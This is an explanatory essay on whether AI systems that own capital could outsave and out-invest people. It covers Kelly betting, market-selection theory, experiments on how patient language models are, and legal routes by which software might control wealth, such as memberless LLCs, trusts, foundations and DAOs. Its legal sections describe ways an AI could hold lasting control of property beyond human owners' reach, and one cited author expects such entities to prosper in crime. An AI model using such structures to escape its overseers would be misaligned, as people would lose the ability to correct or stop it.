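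Death also interrupts accumulation. Ramsey had to assume that no later generation would selfishly consume what earlier ones had saved. Andolfatto and Redekop drop that assumption. In their model, a fraction of people die each year and leave their wealth to descendants whose patience is random. Great savers tend to have less patient heirs, so no type of person ends up with everything. People in the model also save less because they might die and don't value what happens to their money afterwards. A 1% yearly chance of dying has about the same effect as adding one percentage point to the discount rate. Human mortality would therefore widen the gap in saving between people and an AI owner that doesn't die.

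Suen, citing work by Pierre-Daniel Sarte, lists progressive taxation among the exceptions. This exception requires neither wages nor a falling return. Progressive taxation gives richer owners a lower return after tax, which can cancel their advantage in patience. A flat tax on everyone's capital income would not do this. In the logarithmic case, it would slow both owners equally and leave the four-point gap between their growth rates unchanged. If the tax fell only on an AI owner with a discount rate of 1%, and people with a discount rate of 5% paid nothing, the tax rate needed to equalise their growth would be 40% at a 10% return, 4% at a 100% return and 80% at a 5% return.

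## Does the highest saver still win when investments can fail?

In the models so far, every owner knew what its capital would earn. Real investments can fail, and an owner who reinvests every dollar can still go broke by putting too much into ones that do. So who ends up with the most depends on how owners invest as well as how much they save.

### A good bet that ruins the bettor

Suppose two owners repeatedly make an even-money bet that wins 55% of the time. The first stakes 10% of its wealth every round and gains 1% a round on average, while the second stakes 30% and gains 3%. But after 100 rounds with 55 wins and 45 losses, the first owner is 65% richer and the second has lost 80% of its wealth.

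This happens because gains and losses multiply. At a 30% stake, one win and one loss leave 1.3 × 0.7 = 0.91 of the original wealth. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the long-run growth rate is the average logarithm of the amount by which each round multiplies wealth:

- staking 10%: 0.55 × ln 1.1 + 0.45 × ln 0.9 = 0.0050, or growth of about 0.5% a round
- staking 30%: 0.55 × ln 1.3 + 0.45 × ln 0.7 = −0.0162, or a loss of about 1.6% a round

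Over many rounds, the fraction of wins settles near 55%, so nearly everyone ends up close to these rates. An owner who starts with $1 million and stakes 30% typically has about nine cents after 1,000 rounds. The average over all possible runs is almost $7 quintillion, but a few extremely lucky runs account for nearly all of it.

The Kelly rule, which J. L. Kelly published in 1956, is to choose the stake with the highest average logarithm of growth. For an even-money bet, that stake is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, here 10%. Halving the stake slows growth much less than doubling it does. A 5% stake still gives three quarters of the maximum growth, while a 20% stake gives roughly none. An AI that saved everything but staked 30% would fall behind a person who staked 10% and spent 2% of her wealth every round.

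For ordinary investments, the long-run growth rate is roughly the average return minus half its variance. With an average return of 10% and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, growth is about 8% a year. If the standard deviation rises to 45 points, growth is close to zero. When returns are risky, the share formula should use this lower growth rate rather than the average return.

### Which investors survive?

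In a market, everyone's trades affect prices and so change the odds. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) surveys research on market selection, the study of which investors remain in the long run. It includes Blume and Easley's 1992 model, in which investors follow fixed rules for how much to save and how to divide their savings among assets, each of which pays out only if a particular event happens. If all save at the same rate, those who divide their savings in proportion to the true probabilities of the events eventually own everything. This is the Kelly rule, which maximises the average logarithm of wealth. If nobody follows it, someone who predicts badly may beat someone who predicts well.

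In *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000), investors choose how much to save. They are all equally patient, and markets are complete, so they can trade claims on every possible event. Under these assumptions, investors who predict accurately prosper and the others lose their wealth. Accurate investors no longer need to follow the Kelly rule, because a cautious investor can make up for lower growth by saving more.

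*If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) extends this result to investors who differ in patience. With complete markets and a limit on the economy's total resources, only patience and beliefs determine who survives. A less patient or less accurate investor plans to spend less and less relative to its rivals, and its attitude to risk affects only how quickly its spending approaches zero. Among investors who all eventually learn the truth, those with more unknowns to estimate learn more slowly and do not survive.

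Greater patience can make up for less accurate forecasts, and vice versa. An investor's survival depends on the sum of its discount rate and its forecasting error, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of the true probability of what happens to the probability the investor gave it. Any investor whose sum is above the lowest in the market eventually loses everything.

The owner who stakes 30% on the 55% bet is acting like a Kelly investor who thinks the bet wins 65% of the time. Whatever odds the market sets, that mistake lowers the owner's growth by 2.1 percentage points a round compared with an accurate rival. If an AI with a discount rate of 1% makes this mistake on one such bet a year, its discount rate and lost growth add up to 3.1%. It would lose to accurate people with a discount rate of 3% but beat accurate people with a rate of 5%. It would have to think the bet wins about 69%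 of the time to lose to the people with the 5% rate.

Attitudes to risk matter again if the economy keeps growing. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, considers investors who may be wrong about the economy's average growth rate, and finds that only those with the lowest "survival index" last. Muraviev (2011), in *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses*, derives a more general index, which in Yan's case reduces to

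ρ + θg + ½(e/σ)²

where g is the economy's long-run growth rate, σ is its volatility and e is the error in the investor's growth forecast. As before, θ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value, but in these models it also measures dislike of risk. The table assumes growth of 5% and volatility of 10%.

| Owner | Discount rate (ρ) | θ | Forecast error | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
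| Accurate AI | 1% | 1 | none | 6% |
| Over-optimistic AI | 1% | 1 | 3 points | 10.5% |
| Accurate AI with a higher θ | 1% | 2 | none | 11% |
| Accurate person | 5% | 1 | none | 10% |

The first AI would eventually own everything. Without it, the person would win, despite being much less patient than the other two AIs. Yan, by contrast, stresses that even slight differences in preferences can let an investor with badly wrong beliefs take over.

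A low θ helps in a growing economy because it makes an owner save more, but it also makes the owner take bigger risks. Once an owner saves everything, lowering θ further only increases the risk-taking. An AI with a θ of 0.1, which might well reinvest its whole income, would stake 76% of its wealth on the 55% bet and typically lose about 29% a round. The AI that valued its thousandth data centre almost as much as its first could therefore save the most and still be among the first to go broke. It could avoid this only if it were more averse to risk than to postponing spending, or if it were bound to a safer investment rule.

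### How long mistakes take to matter

Yan's calibrations imply that markets eliminate mistaken investors "excessively" slowly. Majumdar (2026), in *Physical Extinction and Long-Run Pricing under Time-Varying Beliefs*, derives how quickly this happens when two investors differ only in their forecasts. At the table's volatility and a θ of 1, an investor who is always wrong about growth by one percentage point takes about 140 years to see its wealth halve relative to an accurate rival's. At a θ of 2, this takes twice as long. If the investor's errors fade quickly enough, it keeps some of its wealth forever.

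Mistakes may do more harm when there are many assets to invest in. *Wealth share analysis with "fundamentalist/chartist" heterogeneous agents* (2014) reports that Fedyk and co-authors found that with many assets, even errors that seem small can cause severe long-run losses. This is probably because the losses add up. If an error on one asset lowers growth by 0.1 points a year, similar independent errors on 50 assets could lower it by 5 points, more than the four-point gap in patience between the AI and the person.

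### When the better investor loses

These results depend on investors being able to bet against each other's mistakes. Blume and Easley give an example with two equally patient investors and only one asset, which doubles their money each period. One investor knows this, while the other thinks it will triple. The optimist saves three eighths of its wealth each period and the accurate investor saves a quarter. Both earn the same return, so the accurate investor's share of their combined wealth falls from a half to under 2% in ten periods. If the accurate investor could also buy a claim that paid out only when the asset doubled, it could profit from the optimist's mistake.

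The optimist saves more because both investors have a θ of 0.5. With a θ above 1, expecting a higher return would make it spend more. The example suggests that an AI could outsave people only because it was too optimistic, and might never lose out because of the mistake. Blume and Easley also cite a model by Beker and Chattopadhyay in which the only assets are money and one risky investment, and the market drives out a patient investor with correct beliefs.

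Even in complete markets, the more accurate investor may not win. Recursive preferences separate dislike of risk from dislike of uneven spending over time. Majumdar cites work by Borovička showing that a less accurate investor with such preferences can dominate when the dislike of risk is stronger than the dislike of uneven spending. One reason is that optimism leads a cautious investor to hold more of the risky assets that pay best.

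Reckless investors eventually lose their share of wealth even as a group, if the group is finite. De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann argued in 1991 that a lucky few could grow fast enough to raise the group's share even if most failed, but Blume and Easley reply that this requires an infinite number of investors. If a million owners each independently staked 30% on the 55% bet, their combined wealth would keep up with the expected return for only about 300 rounds. Copies of one AI model might do worse, because they would probably all make the same bets.

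### If people and AIs get the same advice

Trammell and Patel expect talent for investing to stop mattering once AIs do the investing, because everyone with the same budget for advice will get equally good advice. People would still differ in how much risk they take. If everyone saves at the same rate and can make the same investments, and at least some people invest in an approximately Kelly-like way, those people eventually hold almost all the world's wealth. More exactly, for any fraction below 100%, the probability that they hold at least that share approaches 1 over time. This claim leaves aside some technicalities. If the rich have access to better investments, the winners come only from those who started out richest.

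This argument depends heavily on the assumption that everyone saves at the same rate, whereas Sandroni's cautious investors survive because they can save more. Under this argument, AIs also have no special advantage over people, since a person can tell an AI adviser to follow the Kelly rule.

An index fund would give people the same protection without any advice. Suppose all human wealth were in a fund that owned the same fraction of every asset in the world. The AIs together would own the rest in the same proportions, so as a group they would earn the same return before fees. A skilled AI investor could beat that return only at the expense of other AIs. Real index funds leave out assets that the public cannot buy, which weakens this protection.

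If people and AIs held the same portfolio and the same beliefs, AIs would lose their advantage in accuracy and differ only in saving more. They would then overtake people at the same pace as in the earlier examples with equal returns. An adviser could recommend saving more, but the client would have to agree to spend less.

### If the best advice is scarce

Suppose AI owners knew that the 55% bet was favourable while people thought it was a coin toss. People would not bet, and would miss 0.5% growth a round. With ten such opportunities a year, they would miss about five percentage points of annual growth, again more than the four-point gap in patience.

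People might use prices to learn some of what the AIs knew. Blume and Easley note that private information would give no advantage if prices reflected everything informed investors knew. There is little evidence on what happens when prices reveal only part of it. In *Market Selection and Asymmetric Information*, Mailath and Sandroni (2000) find that how an investor gathers information affects its chances of survival, depending on the kind of information. Blume and Easley say the central result is that better-informed traders drive out less-informed ones under some conditions, and they call the model a very elaborate example. In another model they cite, by Sciubba, informed investors have to pay for their information, and uninformed investors survive.

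The cost of advice is a problem mainly for people who invest alone. If good advice costs $10,000 a year and adds two percentage points to returns, it pays for itself only for investors with more than $500,000. The fee would take a tenth of a $100,000 portfolio each year, but only 0.01% of an AI's $100 million. But 10,000 people with $100,000 each could pool their money in a fund and pay $1 a year apiece, if the adviser charged the fund the same fee.

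Pooling would not help if the owners of the best AI refused to sell its advice. Trammell and Patel think that some investors, such as a trading firm with years of private knowledge, may have an advantage early on, but that this knowledge will gradually lose its value. A temporary advantage would do limited harm. If AIs with 1% of all wealth earned two percentage points more than people for 20 years, and both sides otherwise grew equally fast, the AIs' share would rise to only about 1.5%. A permanent two-point advantage would keep compounding, and for owners with logarithmic utility it would have the same effect as a discount rate two points lower.

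## Would AI systems save more than people?

The AIs' 99% saving rate and 1% discount rate in the earlier examples were assumptions. Nobody can check these rates directly, because no AI has yet owned its income and chosen freely what to do with it, but there are good data for people.

### How much people save

Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes (2004), in *Do the Rich Save More?*, used three surveys of American households and found that the bottom fifth by income saved less than 5% of their income, while the top 5% saved more than 40%. Saez and Zucman (2016), in *Wealth Inequality in the United States since 1913*, used tax records to estimate how much each group's wealth had grown, subtracted the effect of rising asset prices, and treated the rest as saving. Averaged over about a century, the richest 1% saved 20 to 25% of their income and the bottom 90% saved about 3%. Because the rich own so much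 of the wealth, their saving rates matter most for the human share of wealth.

Dynan and her co-authors also found that differences in patience alone could not explain why the rich save more. The evidence fit better with saving as a precaution against bad times and saving to leave money to children. An AI has no heirs who might squander its fortune, but it also has no children to provide for, which is one of the main reasons people build fortunes.

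### Reasons to expect high saving

An AI that does not expect to die has no deadline for spending its money, and it may need to spend very little. A person has to eat every day, but an AI could in principle save its software to a disk, switch itself off for 50 years and leave its money in an index fund. At a 5% annual return, the fund would grow more than elevenfold, and the AI would have spent almost nothing.

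An owner with small needs saves much of its income even if it has no wish to be rich. If an AI earns $1 million a year and wants to buy only $50,000 worth of things, it saves the other 95% unless it gives that money away or stops working. Being satisfied with its consumption therefore leads an owner to save more, although being satisfied with the amount of capital it has would lead it to save less.

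In his conversation with Patel, Trammell gave the example of a person who would always want more capital because he wants to explore the universe or turn his head into "a galaxy brain". More ordinary motives can have the same effect. People compete for political or religious influence, and in such an arms race no amount of capital is ever enough. A utilitarian who wants to maximize happiness could always use more wealth to create more happy beings.

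Patel thought some rich people today already behave like this. Mark Zuckerberg hires martial arts instructors and dancers, but most of his wealth is Meta stock. He controls the company and could have it pay out its profits for him to spend, but he prefers to have it build data centres.

Patel also made an argument that does not depend on what any particular AI wants. Human tastes exist partly because evolution favoured ancestors who had them, and he expects a similar selection for growth among AIs and the firms they help to run. An entity that spends its money on human baristas will grow more slowly than one that buys computing power, so the second kind should come to dominate even if no AI ever turns against people.

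An AI may also find it easier than a person to keep to a savings plan. People who resolve to start saving next year often change their minds when next year comes. An AI could hand its assets to a program that blocks early withdrawals, although anyone able to edit the program could still undo the plan.

### Imas on satiation and status

Imas accepted part of this. He saw no reason why a fully autonomous AI would prefer to deal with humans, and he told Patel that if an owner wants accumulation for its own sake, the story is "totally right". But he didn't think preferences usually work that way. People satisfy their material wants and then seek the admiration of their peers, a pattern he found in Augustine and Rousseau. On this view, a fortune is mostly a means to status. The great industrialists, for example, accumulated capital and then used it to buy things or build libraries.

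This could apply to AIs too, if they learn from human writing to care what others think of them. An AI that wanted admiration might give generously. But status-seeking disperses fortunes only where spending or giving earns more admiration than having wealth. If owners admire whoever has the most, they all have to keep saving to maintain their status, and the result is the arms race that Trammell described.

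Imas also expected returns to fall. Data centres pay very well now, but once everybody has plenty of capital, further investment will pay less and the rich will consume more. He thinks something like this has happened since 1820, with many more people investing but rising consumption keeping people in work. Patel replied that investment used to need workers, whereas robots could carry out future investment by themselves. Falling returns also discourage human savers, and they didn't change the gap in growth rates in the earlier example of the two owners.

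Patel then suggested that a couple of exceptional owners who accumulate capital for its own sake might be enough, because their part of the economy would outgrow the rest. Imas replied that he had "nothing to say about that".

### Would a few exceptional accumulators be enough?

Suppose 1,000 AI systems that own capital start out equally rich and earn 10% a year on their wealth. One saves 99% of its income, and the rest save 20%, roughly the rate of the richest Americans. After about 87 years, that one system owns half of their combined wealth. If only one system in a million saves 99%, this takes 175 years, so making such savers a thousand times rarer only about doubles the time.

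If there is a 2% chance each year that somebody shuts down an AI system that is accumulating wealth, retrains it or takes its money, the system has only about a 17% chance of lasting 87 years. A large group of these systems would lose 2% of its wealth a year, but its wealth would still grow much faster than everyone else's. The yearly loss would have to reach about 8% to hold the group back.

Today's models would face a far higher rate of loss. Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025) could not run one of their *EconEvals* tests on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, because Google had already retired it. If models are replaced that quickly, none would keep its savings long enough for thrift to pay off, unless both the savings and the wish to accumulate passed to its successor. If both did, replacing the model would not interrupt the accumulation. If developers instead chose each new model's goals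 afresh, selection would favour whatever made a model sell, and customers have little reason to buy an AI that keeps what it earns.

Patel's argument from selection therefore depends on inheritance. It also concerns growth rather than saving itself. Some of those most eager to accumulate wealth would ruin themselves, as in the earlier betting example.

### What developers could choose instead

Developers can already shape some economic preferences, such as attitudes to risk, to some extent. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between portfolios with different average returns and risks. All were risk averse, to different degrees. The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) one open model to have a risk attitude chosen in advance, and its choices closely matched the target. Nobody has yet shown that developers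 can also train a model to have a lasting habit of saving or of handing money over.

Generosity seems fairly easy to change as well. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had models divide money with another player. Most favoured equal splits, and their choices suggested a stronger aversion to inequality than people typically show in such experiments. An owner that gave away half of what it received would accumulate capital slowly. But rewording the prompt, for instance to hide the social setting, reliably moved the models towards maximising their own payoff.

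A developer could aim for an AI that passes its earnings to people, and somebody else could aim for one that keeps them. For example, a billionaire who trusted neither his children nor a foundation might want an AI that would never spend his fortune.

Some goals would give an AI little use for a fortune. An AI that only wants to finish today's task doesn't need money tomorrow. One that wants to keep an archive online for $1 million a year needs $20 million invested at a 5% return. More money would only protect it against accidents, though an AI that wanted to be almost certain of success might keep saving for that reason alone. An AI that kept earning more than it needed would still accumulate a surplus by default, so developers would have to decide where that money should go.

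Upkeep could also absorb much of an AI's income. If an AI runs on $1 million of chips that lose 30% of their value a year, it has to spend $300,000 a year replacing them, plus the cost of electricity. At a 5% return, it would need $6 million of other capital to cover the replacements. Switching off would avoid these costs, but an AI that has to keep up with competitors can't switch off for long.

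### When an AI buys computing power for itself

Whether an AI's upkeep counts as consumption depends on whether the AI is an agent or a machine. Economists usually treat people as agents who consume and machines as objects in which people invest, so a worker's lunch is consumption and a new machine part is investment. *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018) drops this distinction. As Korinek told the Darden School of Business, "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity". In his framework, both absorb resources to maintain, improve or multiply themselves, and both supply labour or other services to production.

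If each unit of type i (human or machine) absorbs resources x_i, then the number of units in the next period is

L_i′ = G_i(x_i) × L_i

where L_i is the current number, adjusted for quality, and G_i is a growth factor that rises with x_i. At subsistence G_i equals 1 and the population stays constant. One can describe the behaviour of either type as maximising satisfaction or as maximising growth, and the mathematics is the same. As Korinek noted later that year, a machine does not need to be conscious to absorb resources.

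Land, energy and other resources in fixed supply limit how many people and machines there can be. In Korinek's simplest example, if these resources earn a third of output, people benefit from machines once a machine produces 1.5 times as much per unit of upkeep as a person does. If people own all the fixed resources, the machines earn exactly their upkeep and have nothing left to save. Korinek points out that the allocation of resources would be the same whether the machines were human property or "emancipated but broke".

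Machines that acquire their own land or energy can go further. At the other extreme, machines produce only for other machines, and Korinek argues that such an economy would not collapse for lack of human customers. He finds that if machines keep getting more productive, human wages and the human population fall towards zero. This does not happen if machines never get property rights, if they have no use for the scarce inputs behind the goods people need, or if they need human labour for something essential.

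Korinek also observes that machines and people face different prices. Suppose money earns 5% a year, the price of computing falls by 20% and the prices of things people buy stay the same. A person who waits a year can buy 5% more, but an AI that spends its money on computing can buy 31% more. The falling price makes waiting more attractive to the AI, but it also makes the AI richer, so it can afford to spend more now. In the earlier notation, the first effect is larger and the AI saves more only if its θ is below 1.

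An AI's saving rate is difficult to calculate when the AI buys computing for its own use. Suppose its investments earn $100 million. It spends $10 million on the electricity it runs on, $30 million on chips to think with, and $60 million on a data centre that serves customers. An accountant who treats the AI as a firm deducts the electricity from income as a cost, counts the other $90 million as investment, and gets a saving rate of 100%. One who treats it as a person counts the electricity and chips as consumption, like a person's food and luxuries, and gets 60%.

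The AI's chips could be treated the way national accounts treat owner-occupied houses. A new house counts as investment, and each year the rent that the owner would otherwise have paid counts as consumption. If the AI has $30 million of chips that it could rent out for $12 million a year, and they lose $9 million in value either way, then a year of private thinking leaves it with chips worth $21 million, whereas renting them out would have left it with $33 million in chips and cash. The AI has therefore consumed $12 million, unless the thinking made it a better investor, in which case part of that was investment. Whether the thinking is called consumption or investment makes no difference to dilution, because only the growth of the AI's wealth matters.

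Copies are harder to classify. Patel raised the case of a von Neumann probe, an imagined spacecraft that travels to other solar systems and builds copies of itself there. Suppose each probe spends its whole income building one copy every 50 years. If probes are capital, they save everything, but if each is a person who owns itself, the copy is more like a child and the parent has saved nothing. The number of probes grows by 1.4% a year in both cases. Trammell pointed out that GDP includes only consumption and investment goods, so if probes counted as people, their spread might not appear in it. He thought labour's share of income, as usually measured, could then be high even in a galaxy full of probes.

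### What sooner-or-later questions reveal

Fish and colleagues tried to measure how patient language models are by asking 16 of them to choose, for a user, between $100 now and a larger amount in a month, six months, a year or five years. They varied the larger amount, repeated each question 20 times and reversed the order of the answers half the time. The choices implied yearly interest rates from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini, which would wait a year for about $104, to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which would wait a year for about $112. Newer models tended to be more consistent. The researchers also tested six of the models with 36 different names for the user, and the name hardly affected the answers.

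These rates may have little to do with patience. Someone who can earn 5% at a bank should choose $100 now over $104 in a year, however patient she is, because the bank would turn the $100 into $105. A model that gives a user sensible advice will therefore tend to reproduce market interest rates.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) compared small models with people on a standard set of 27 such questions. The models' discount rates were three to eight times lower than people's. By the usual formula for this test, $100 in 30 days would be worth about $72 today to the average person in the comparison group and $88 to $95 to the models. But even at the lowest of these rates, $100 in a year would be worth about $63 today, compared with $89 to $96 at the rates Fish and colleagues found. The two experiments used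 different models and questions, and the models may not have a single discount rate to measure. Step-by-step reasoning made a model with 4 billion parameters less patient and one with 8 billion more patient.

The same researchers offered models a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, and gave some of them a deadline of one to five years, which only the $20,000 could meet. The 4-billion-parameter model still chose the larger sum about half the time, mostly because of the order in which the options appeared. Of 30 models, only leading commercial ones such as Claude, o3 and GPT-5.4 chose correctly at least 95% of the time. Adding a signal to the small model's internal activity multiplied the odds that it would favour a long-term answer by about 3.4.

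Other tests have found even less of a stable preference. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) told 12 models to be oriented to either the future or the present, then asked them about sums of around 20 cents. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini, became much more or less patient as instructed, and also chose patiently when told to answer as an AI. Most of the others barely responded to the instructions, GPT-4o sometimes shifted in the opposite direction to the instruction, and Grok-3 gave the same answer every time. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which used sums of about $25 to $85, most models did not become steadily more willing to wait as the reward for waiting rose and the delay shrank.

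These experiments are weak evidence of how an AI owner would behave. The models had no money, did not keep the payoffs they chose, and often decided on somebody else's behalf. A long-term owner would make thousands of connected decisions, remember them, and bear the losses. The experiments are better evidence that whoever writes the prompt or controls the model can change how patient it appears.

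### AIs in charge of a business

Running a business comes closer to ownership, because earlier decisions affect later ones. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. They told it to make a profit, but it lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and gave staff discounts when they asked. Newer models did better in a later phase. Claude's training to be helpful may have made it bad at accumulating money, although incompetence would also explain much of the loss.

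Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs built *Vending-Bench* (2025), a simulation in which an AI agent operates a vending machine over a long period. Each step is easy, but performance often deteriorated as the run went on. An owner that loses track of its business after some months will not compound its wealth for a century. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this obstacle is probably temporary.

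A more recent simulation, *AutoVend* (2026), shows why an AI's success in business is little evidence of how much it would choose to save. The agent receives 40,000 in cash, 20 empty vending machines and a catalogue of 1,372 products, and has 180 days to trade. Its instructions are to maximise net assets, defined as cash plus the cost of all unexpired stock. It can lose money on rent, labour, fees, fines and spoiled goods, but it can't buy anything for its own benefit, so its saving rate is 100% by design. The goal also expires on day 180, so the agent has no reason to care about profits after that.

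A better test would let an AI earn money over several years, offer it things it might want to buy, and let it choose whether to spend the money, give it away, or save it. The way its developers trained it would still influence the result, as it would with a real AI owner.

### Could people save as much?

Longer human lives would somewhat slow the growth of AIs' share of wealth. If medicine removed a 1% yearly chance of dying, people's discount rate would fall from 5% to 4%. AIs with a discount rate of 1% and logarithmic utility would then need about 153 years, instead of 115, to go from 1% of the world's wealth to half.

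The prospect of powerful AI may encourage people to save. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that expect AI to take over all work and expect the richest households at that moment to control most of the AI labour. Capital then gives its holders a claim on future AI labour as well as a return. Lenders give up that claim, so they demand interest of 10 to 16% a year, compared with about 3% otherwise. Maresca likens the result to a prisoner's dilemma, because all households save more but none gets ahead of the others. The extra wealth would give people a larger starting share relative to AI systems that own capital, but this motive for saving disappears once the AI has arrived.

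AI advisers might keep people saving for longer. According to *AI Financial Advice* (2026), the saving plans that a language model recommends to households imply unusually high patience. Much of the advice consists of rules of thumb, and 31% of the recommended saving rates were multiples of 10%. The recommendations may also be high to offset people's tendency to save less than advised.

Once created, a locked fund would not depend on anyone's patience. Suppose AIs own 1% of all wealth, and people put a tenth of theirs into funds that reinvest 99% of their income and earn the same return as the AIs. The human share then never falls below about 91%, however much people spend from the rest of their wealth. If people lock away only a hundredth of their wealth, the human share levels off at about half. If they wait until AIs own half of all wealth before locking away a tenth of theirs, it falls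 to about 9%.

Such funds would preserve humanity's share mostly as wealth that no living person could spend. People could still use it to vote at shareholder meetings, and the founders could allow withdrawals in an emergency. But someone would have to decide what counts as an emergency, and each generation would be tempted to declare one so that it could spend the money.

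## Can an AI own anything under present law?

No country is known to let an AI system hold title to anything, meaning to own it legally rather than just possess or control it. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers, 2026) explains that in the United States, AI systems are not legal persons and have no rights or duties of their own. A federal appeals court relied on this in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). The computer scientist Stephen Thaler had tried to register the copyright in a picture, naming his software as its author. The court ruled against him, partly because a copyright belongs first to its author and a machine cannot own property.

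An AI can still control property that it doesn't own. Since at least 2014, lawyers have discussed ways to give software lasting control of wealth without making it a legal person. If one of these worked, it could have the same economic effect as letting an AI own the wealth.

### What it means to be a legal person

A legal person need not be human. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) takes the usual definition from the jurist John Chipman Gray, who counts anything with legal rights or duties as a legal person. Companies, ships and municipalities qualify. Liebman also describes a newer theory by the legal scholar Visa Kurki, who treats personhood as a bundle of separate capacities, including owning property, making contracts, suing, being liable for harm and not being somebody else's property. A person can lack some of these. A small child can sue through a guardian but generally cannot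 be liable for causing an injury.

A company has mainly the economic capacities in the bundle. It can own a data centre, borrow money and go to court, but it cannot vote or marry. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) distinguishes natural persons, who have rights because of what they are, from "juristic" persons such as companies, which have some of the same rights for practical reasons. Unlike a human being, a company can have owners. The company holds title to the data centre, and its shareholders are normally its beneficial owners.

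An AI system has none of these capacities, but people can use it to exercise theirs. Under American electronic commerce law, a program can make a contract even if no human looked at the deal, and the contract binds whoever was using the program. If an AI buys a building for its user, the user owns it, but an AI can't buy a building for itself because the sale would have no buyer.

### A company with no members

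The law professor Shawn Bayern proposed a way around this in 2014. It relies on the limited liability company, or LLC, an American form of company whose owners are called members. They can arrange its affairs almost however they like in a contract called the operating agreement. The plan has four steps:

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The operating agreement commits the company to do whatever a particular algorithm decides.
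3. The person gives the company some capital, and perhaps the software and the computers it runs on.
4. The person withdraws, leaving a company with no members.

Under this plan, the company holds title to everything, and the AI controls the company without becoming a legal person. But because nobody owns the company, its reinvested profits would reduce humans' share of total wealth, just as an AI owner's reinvested profits would.

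The fourth step is the most doubtful. Many states have adopted a model statute under which an LLC must dissolve once it has had no members for 90 consecutive days. Bayern argues that the operating agreement can override this rule because it is not on the statute's list of rules that members may not change. Matthew Scherer disputed this reading in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*. Critics argue that the law allows a company to have no members only for a short time, while it finds a new member or winds up. The model statute also defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members, so a court might ask whose agreement it is after they have all left.

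Bayern's alternative is to have two LLCs own each other, so that each always has a member. This avoids the 90-day rule, but a judge could still decide that neither company has a genuine owner. No court is known to have ruled on either version.

### Human directors, trusts and foundations

Lynn LoPucki argued in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that the law in most countries would let algorithms have exclusive control of most kinds of legal entity, not just LLCs. He called a legal entity with no human controllers an algorithmic entity, and expected such entities to prosper first in crime, where having no humans to arrest would be a particular advantage.

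In the simplest version, a company has human directors and shareholders on paper, and they do whatever the software tells them. This needs no new law, but it works only as long as the people cooperate. A director can ignore the software, and the shareholders can replace the directors or sell their shares. Delaware requires corporate directors to be natural persons, and British companies need at least one human director. Directors also have legal duties that they cannot simply delegate, and a court could hold them responsible if they approved a ruinous decision without examining it.

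In a trust, a trustee holds title to property and must use it for the benefit of others. Most trusts have human beneficiaries, but a purpose trust exists to do something, such as maintain a grave, and in principle someone could set one up to keep an AI running. The trustee would still have to be a person or a company. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that many American states have adopted, also makes it hard for such a trust to accumulate wealth. Courts will enforce the trust for only 21 years, although some states allow much longer. A court can also decide that the trust has more property than it needs, and the surplus then normally goes to the person who set it up or to that person's heirs. If an AI cost $1 million a year to run and investments earned 5%, the trust would need about $20 million, so a trust with $100 million would have a surplus of about $80 million.

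A foundation is better suited to this. In much of continental Europe it is a legal person with a purpose and a board but no owners, so nobody has to withdraw. The founder could tell the board to follow an AI's advice. But in Germany and Switzerland, public authorities supervise most foundations and can replace board members who neglect the foundation's purpose. An AI would therefore keep control only if both the board and the authority allowed it.

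### Organisations run by blockchain software

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, pools money under rules written into blockchain software. People who hold its tokens usually vote on how to use the money. Several American states have laws recognising DAOs. Wyoming's 2021 law let them register as a kind of LLC and let software manage them, provided somebody could update the software.

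Registration matters most when an organisation is sued or can't pay its debts. In 2022, the US commodities regulator sued Ooki DAO, an unregistered organisation that ran a trading platform. A federal court ruled that the regulator could sue it as an association of its members, and later ordered it to pay a penalty and shut down. In a separate case about a predecessor of the project, a judge allowed victims of a hack to argue that the token holders were partners, and so personally liable for the organisation's debts. If an AI controlled the wallets holding most of such an organisation's tokens, creditors would still look for a human to pay.

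The table compares these arrangements, assuming that an AI makes the decisions in each.

| Arrangement | Who holds title | Whom creditors can sue | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLC without members | The company | The company, and perhaps its founder if the founder abused the form | A court, or the state if the company misses its filings; possibly the 90-day rule |
| Company with compliant human directors | The company | The company, and sometimes the directors | The shareholders or a court |
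| Purpose trust | The trustee | The trustee | A court, or the passing of a time limit |
| Foundation | The foundation | The foundation, and sometimes its board | The supervising authority or a court |
| Registered DAO | The organisation | The organisation | Its members or the state; in Wyoming, also a year of inactivity |
| Unregistered DAO | Probably its members jointly | The organisation, and possibly its members | Its members or a court |

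### Delaware's proposed AI company

An AI can run a business without holding any office in it. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop where an AI agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets prices and hires staff. However, an AI cannot easily run a company as its official manager. Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, told a state commission that an AI agent could be used to raise money or buy companies. But according to Government Technology, she thought it probably could not start an LLC, because of the "human touches" in the state's rules.

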